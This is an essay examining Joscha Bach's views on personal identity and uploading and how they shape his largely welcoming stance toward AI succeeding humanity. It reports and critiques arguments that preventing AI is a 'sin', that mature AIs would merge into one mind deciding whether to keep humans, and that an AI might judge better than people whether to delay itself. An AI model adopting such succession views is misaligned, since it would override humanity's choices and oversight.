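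Weir objects that two people who differ from each other can't both be identical to one earlier person. Wiley replies that personal identity, unlike identity in mathematics, runs only backwards, from a later person to an earlier one. This avoids the contradiction, but partly by changing what "identity" means. Wiley is defending uploading in general. His account, like Bach's, treats original and copy symmetrically, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about survival. For Wiley, both women in the copying case are the one who ate breakfast, whereas for Bach, strictly speaking, neither is. Even on Wiley's view, though, the women are two people after an hour apart, so deleting either one would delete a person.

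The objection from separate instances would fail if open individualism were true, the view that there is only one subject of experience, who lives every life. Bach's claim that consciousness has no identity sounds like this view. Thisdell's *God and Open Individualism*, an essay about meditation that doesn't discuss Bach, describes how easy it is to confuse the two claims. At one stage of Thisdell's practice, awareness seemed impersonal and the same in everyone, but he noticed that he couldn't tell from this whether everyone shares one consciousness or each person has their own of the same kind. Bach described to Fridman an experience in which every observer is "in some sense you", but he didn't endorse this as literally true. His view of continuity is closer to what Thisdell calls empty individualism, the view that each subject is a single moment of experience.

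### Who gets rescued?

Transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and death through technology, usually recommend uploading as a way to go on living. Weir argues that their case for it is incoherent. They promise people a future of their own, which is worth wanting so badly only if survival is a deep fact, as most of us assume. But they explain how someone could survive uploading by saying that a person is just a pattern, which denies that survival is a deep fact. Weir is criticising transhumanism in general, but the problem looks worse for Bach, because if nobody really lasts from Monday to Tuesday, an upload made on Tuesday can't rescue the person who was dying on Monday.

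A transhumanist might keep the deep fact and argue that people survive a gradual change. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain with a circuit that does the same job. You would presumably survive that, since otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing you. If the step is repeated until the whole brain is artificial, you should still be there. Weir answers that he could probably also survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike bricks, the circuits do what neurons do, but that answers Weir only if preserving the function is enough to preserve the person, which is the point in dispute. Bach's proposal that people gradually move to a new substrate resembles Chalmers' case, but Bach doesn't need Chalmers' conclusion because he isn't promising that anyone will survive.

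Bach himself doesn't seem to want to be rescued. On Into the Impossible, he recalled receiving a very pessimistic diagnosis in his early twenties and finding that he was all right with dying. He said that he doesn't want anyone to revive him or freeze his body, because he finds existence "painful and burdensome and tedious", and that he stays alive for the people he loves who depend on him. He had told Fridman in 2023 that as he gets older he identifies less with the person he is and more with being conscious. He would therefore probably tell Weir that the goal was never to save Joscha Bach.

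Weir sees two problems with this way out. First, few people would want an upload on those terms, and he finds the idea of leaving replicas behind unsettling. Second, anyone who values the continuities themselves should want to change as little as possible. The second problem doesn't apply to Bach, who is happy to give up most of the continuities.

But Bach then has to explain why an upload should preserve anyone's aesthetics. If a way of seeing the world deserves to last because it is good, a stranger's equally good one would do just as well, and you have no special reason to upload yourself. If it deserves to last because it is yours, Bach is relying on the self-concern that his theory was meant to weaken.

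He could instead say that survival is a construct but still worth having. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and then learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. She should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness has good reason to value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

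Continuity, as Bach describes it, is more like the cube, because it stays just as useful after people find out that they constructed it. Bamford and Danaher go further and argue that personal identity is largely a social construct, which other people sustain by how they treat someone and what they believe about them. On this view, an upload could rescue a person in the only sense available, but it could also fail to. Bach's own proposal might fail, because an upload that kept his way of seeing the world but none of his memories would not know which children were his.

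## How does this view of the self shape his attitude to AI succeeding humans?

AI succession means that AI replaces or absorbs humans as the leading form of intelligence on Earth. Bach expects something like it and mostly welcomes it. When he explained his view on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2023, he began by saying what he identifies with.

Bach thinks people can choose what they identify with, much as they choose a costume (his stage five of lucidity). Being conscious is the smallest identity he has managed to reduce himself to, because without it he is asleep and no longer an agent. He therefore cares about other conscious agents. He also identifies sometimes as a parent and sometimes as an agent of consciousness on Earth, and different things matter to him in each role. In the second role, he sees humanity as a temporary species that others will replace, much as children replace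 their parents. He then cares that life keeps resisting entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall apart, by building structures that can act and be aware. AI could carry this on in software that adapts without having to die first, so from this perspective preventing AI "looks like a very big sin".

Bach gave a shorter argument on The Inside View the same year. He said that identity is a fiction, and that if we give it up we lose the fear of death. The interviewer asked whether this meant we don't have to worry about AI. Bach replied, "Of course, you don't have to," and added that worrying about anything is in some sense a choice.

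The shorter argument relies on Bach's view of the self, but the longer one doesn't. A conservationist may believe that she will be the same person until she dies and still care more about the living world than about herself, while someone who accepts that she lasts only a moment may remain devoted to human beings. A theory of what makes a person the same over time also doesn't determine whether a species ought to last. So Bach's view of the self removes one motive for resisting succession, the fear of one's own end, but gives no reason to want it. His reason is that he values consciousness and complexity more than humans as such.

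### The fungi and photosynthesis

Fridman asked Bach how many of the possible futures with AI he would be happy with. Bach said it depends on the perspective he takes, and that human perspectives govern most of his life. He then took a longer view, describing the rise of photosynthesis, which displaced many fungi and algae and later made animals possible. He imagined the fungi getting together to slow and regulate photosynthesis because it might kill them, and said, "This doesn't look good to me."

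On The Inside View, Bach used the same comparison when asked whether he would let his wife and children die so that a thousand new AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which have roughly the full range of human mental abilities) could exist. He didn't say yes or no. He asked the interviewer to imagine being a microbe in a world of thin films and undersea vents, clever enough to want photosynthesis delayed for a few billion years. A delay would have spared many microbes, but it would also have held back everything that came later. Some of the old forms of life still live around the vents.

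The biology is imprecise, because fungi probably appeared long after photosynthesis began, but that hardly affects the argument. A bigger problem is that we are glad photosynthesis spread because we descend from organisms that benefited, and the descendants of almost any upheaval could say the same. Humans also have plans and friendships to lose, which microbes did not.

The interviewer objected that the microbes wouldn't have pressed the button if they had thought the change had a 10% chance of working and a 90% chance of killing everyone. Bach replied with a long comparison to the forests in *The Lord of the Rings*, but didn't address the odds. Photosynthesis was terrible for many of the organisms alive when it arose and good in the long run, but that doesn't show whether the same would be true of AI.

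### A single mind

Bach told Fridman that mature AIs would probably merge. Animals have separate bodies, but software that can run on any substrate doesn't, so he sees no reason for there to be several AIs. He therefore suspects that effective accelerationists are wrong to expect, as he understands their view, that competing AIs will keep one another in check.

Fridman compared the merger to Genghis Khan telling people to join or die. Bach answered that Khan's approach was slightly worse because it was mostly "die". He said a conqueror can have new children who will be his and not yours, and that this was what people should worry about.

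Bach's view of the self matters most to how he judges what would happen to humans in such a merger. On The Inside View, he predicted that people who uploaded and freed themselves of their limits would all become the same entity. He thought their personal continuity mattered less than having such an interesting consciousness on the planet. But if persons really do last, the merger could end every one of them, however good the result. People who stayed outside would depend on the merged entity's goodwill. Bach said it might decide to keep us around if it could love us.

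### What doesn't depend on the self

Much of Bach's case would stand even if he were wrong about personal identity. Part of it is that humanity will probably die out anyway. He told Fridman that he doesn't have high hopes of humans being around in a million years, and that the damage we do to the climate may not show until generations later. On The Inside View he compared us to swarming locusts, since any group that restrained itself would lose out to groups that kept consuming. He suspects that if humanity continues, it will be thanks to AI.

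A species with a million years left has time to spend fifty of them making AI safer, but Bach wants to hurry because technological society may not last many more decades. Another long slump in AI research could then mean that we had missed our last chance. When the interviewer asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, Bach said he couldn't put numbers on it.

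Suppose building AGI now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and waiting thirty years would halve that risk. Building it now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome. If there is a 5% chance that civilisation loses the ability to build AGI in the meantime, waiting gives an 85.5% chance (0.95 × 0.9). If the chance of losing the ability is 15%, waiting gives only 76.5%. These numbers are invented, and they treat never building AGI as being as bad as a catastrophe, an assumption that favours Bach and that Yudkowsky and many others would reject. Even with that assumption, whether waiting is better depends on facts about climate, politics and engineering.

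Bach also thinks that AI probably can't be stopped. He told Fridman that stopping it would take the kind of coordination that has failed to stop carbon emissions. If he is right, nobody will be able to commit the sin of preventing AI. The interviewer on The Inside View pointed out that slowing down is easier than stopping. Bach answered that regulators have the wrong incentives and would block useful AI rather than dangerous AI. He would prefer them to respond to problems after they appear, as they did with cars and the internet. That works for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but the AGI harms that worry people most are not of this kind.

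His remaining forecast is that AI will make life on Earth more complex and interesting. His evidence is that evolution has mostly led to more complexity, with setbacks after catastrophes. This forecast also doesn't depend on whether people persist. If Bach's theory of the self is false, he can still believe that AI is coming, that humans are temporary and that a richer world is worth having, but he can no longer say that people who disappear along the way lose nothing deep. That claim is doubtful even if the theory is true, because each person is a separate stream of experience.

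### How relaxed is he?

Bach said on The Inside View that he didn't know why he should be afraid of AGI. This reflects how he feels more than what he expects to happen. He thinks people can choose their emotions based on how useful they are, so he can consider a disaster possible without being afraid of it.

When Fridman asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that AI will probably kill everyone, Bach said that many people dismiss Yudkowsky with unconvincing arguments. He compared Yudkowsky's fear of progress with that of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who saw no way to make technological society sustainable, though he added that Yudkowsky wouldn't send anyone a bomb. Bach takes the fear "quite seriously". He said there might be large-scale disasters if machines controlled the processes that regulate life on Earth and people could no longer influence them. He mainly objects to what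 Yudkowsky wants to save, which he calls "a very narrow human aesthetic". He hopes that "if we're lucky" humans will become part of something larger.

He was more optimistic about the odds on The Inside View, calling it possible but not very likely that a hostile AGI would wipe out humanity. He worried about a war among AIs and humans that left each AI short of resources and wiped the planet clean before anything interesting could grow back.

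The interviewer also tried to find a case in which Bach would delay AI, such as a 2030 in which a thousand people live on Mars and parents can edit their children's genes. Bach asked whether an AI might not have a better opinion than we do about whether to delay. He named no circumstances in which he would favour a delay, and said that AI research was still too slow. He does want precautions, though, and would start with something small, perhaps an AI like a cat, under safety protocols like those in biotechnology. He thought it would be a bad idea to wake up the whole internet and hope for the best.

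Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who had debated Bach on these risks, had told him that good AI doesn't happen by magic and that if nobody does the work, "you die, Joscha". Bach answered on The Inside View that he expects to die within about thirty years anyway, whereas AGI might or might not kill him. He agreed that somebody has to do the work, and said the most important missing research is on AI that can share purposes with us.

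The remark about dying anyway is a poor reply, because it still matters whether everyone dies at once. When the interviewer pressed a similar point, Bach said he was arguing that consciousness happens to run on human brains and could run on something else, and denied that he was arguing from the fact that all humans die. But he had also said that he accepts his own death because his family continues through his children. That is a reason to avoid extinction, which would end every family, unless AIs can count as children too.

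### Children and mindchildren

Bach calls future AIs our "mind children". In a tweet that the interviewer read to him, he wrote that he didn't want to die but wanted even more for them to live, because they would be more lucid than us and more likely to make the right decisions. When the interviewer asked whether he cared about them more than about his actual children, Bach said, "I think that I care about all my children." The interviewer added "Equally", but Bach neither accepted nor rejected the word. Elsewhere in the interview, he said he could imagine dying for an artificial mind if it was interesting enough, though that would mean sacrificing his own life, not his family's.

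His praise in the tweet was also conditional, since he thinks AIs should make our decisions only if we build them right. He expects stupid AI to come first. He calls today's systems golems, after the clay servant of Jewish legend that carries out whatever script someone puts under its tongue.

Bach says that even in the best case, our descendants will slowly become so alien that we would no longer care about them, nor they about what we value. The word "mindchildren" suggests heirs who will carry on something of ours, but anyone who hopes to live on through them would have to be satisfied with descendants who eventually become this alien.

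### Choosing for other people

Being able to choose an identity doesn't determine which one to choose. Bach holds that values are means to a world one would like to live in. If so, what people like comes before their values, and someone who likes a world with humans in it has good reason to identify with humans. Bach also told Fridman that nobody else should choose your identity for you, which seems to leave Yudkowsky free to keep his own.

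Bach recommends a broad identity because he thinks agents should play the longest game they can. A cancer plays a shorter game than the body it grows in, and usually dies with it. This comparison is a good reason not to wreck the living world we depend on. It is a much weaker argument for making way for AI, because a healthy cell keeps its own body going and doesn't help another body replace it.

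Even if Bach has chosen well for himself, he can't accept the end of humanity on everyone else's behalf. He would press the red button that ended his old identity if his family agreed, but other people might not press it. On The Inside View he said that Yudkowsky shouldn't be dictator of the world because "I don't want to live in his aesthetics", and billions of people could object to Bach's aesthetics for the same reason. He also refused a hypothetical offer of ten dollars for his dog's life, even though he and his family would forget that the dog had existed. So he seems to think that a death can be wrong even when nobody misses the one who died.

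In a 2026 conversation on Into the Impossible, Bach criticised religions for installing a god in children's minds, because he believes people have a right to mental autonomy. Earlier in the same conversation, he had described an AGI that would run itself on every organism and merge all of reality into one mind, which seems to conflict with that right. He also said that when two minds meet, they should act like adults and show each other their source code, and that the more capable one could help the other read its own. This sounds like a negotiation, but he didn't say what happens to a mind that refuses.

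Bach's best reply is that holding AI back is also a choice made for others. On The Inside View, he asked whether a tribal chief should block technological society to protect a way of life, when that society would save the tribe from drought and its children from early death. He called this a hard question. Unlike extinction, though, a delay leaves later generations free to go ahead with AI. Bach could answer this only by returning to his fear that we are on our last chance, which is a claim about how long civilisation will last.

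### Would the successor be conscious?

By Bach's own standards, it would be a disaster if machines that experience nothing succeeded humans. He told Fridman that language models were golems with "nobody home", though he allowed that the question was complicated. He also said that building conscious AI should be the primary goal. But on Manifold in 2024 he admitted that he did not yet have a good way to tell made-up consciousness from the real thing. If he can't tell, he might welcome a successor that only talks as if it were conscious. His plan is to build small systems and study how they come to notice themselves. He thinks the golems are coming anyway, so this research would help only if it finished before they took over.

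A conscious successor might also suffer. Thomas Metzinger fears that superhuman intelligence would bring superhuman suffering. Bach disagrees. He thinks suffering arises when one part of a mind keeps sending pain signals that another part can't act on, and that an AI could repair this fault if it understood its own workings. He conceded to Fridman that a very fast mind might first go through a long stretch of unpleasant experience, even if it looked short to us.

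A successor could be conscious without being kind, as Genghis Khan was. Bach hopes that a sufficiently lucid AI would work out for itself that it should cooperate with us. According to Bach, Leahy thinks that people simply have preferences, such as not wanting their mothers to die, and must negotiate when these conflict. Bach replies that preferences can change with understanding. Parents learn to want what is good for their children, including trips to the dentist. But these parents already love their children, and an AI that understood us perfectly but didn't care about us would lack that starting point. This is presumably why Bach told Fridman that we need to work out how to build love into machines.

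### Since 2023

In October 2024, Bach appeared in the "Worthy Successor" series on The Trajectory, in which Daniel Faggella asks what kinds of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future. The episode's title, "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games", echoes what Bach had told Fridman a year earlier. The series title fits his view better than an unconditional welcome to AI would, because it implies that an AI must deserve to succeed humans.

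Bach was still discussing much the same questions in 2026. According to the chapter list in Lifeboat's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026), he and Sandberg, a futurist, talked about whether AI could or should become more moral than humans, whether moral motivation requires sentience, and whether superintelligences would converge into a "cosmic singleton".

On Into the Impossible, Bach said that AGI absorbing everything would not necessarily be the end of everything, contrary to what "doomers" believe. He was explaining a joke he had tweeted, which showed the leaders of AI companies as Russian icons. His talk of all souls joining one mind for eternity therefore shouldn't count as a straightforward forecast. Later, and more soberly, he said that we probably can't prevent post-human machines and need an ethics of shared purpose that could include them.

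His views have hardly changed. He still expects AI to merge with what it finds, doubts that anyone can stop it, and thinks a good outcome depends on what kind of mind the AI is. He used to describe AIs merging when they met on the same computers, and he now describes AI merging with all of reality, though partly for comic effect. He has also acted on a proposal he made in 2023, when he said on The Inside View that someone should start an initiative to build conscious AI. By 2026 he was running an institute for machine consciousness and inviting Keating's listeners to its conference in San Francisco.
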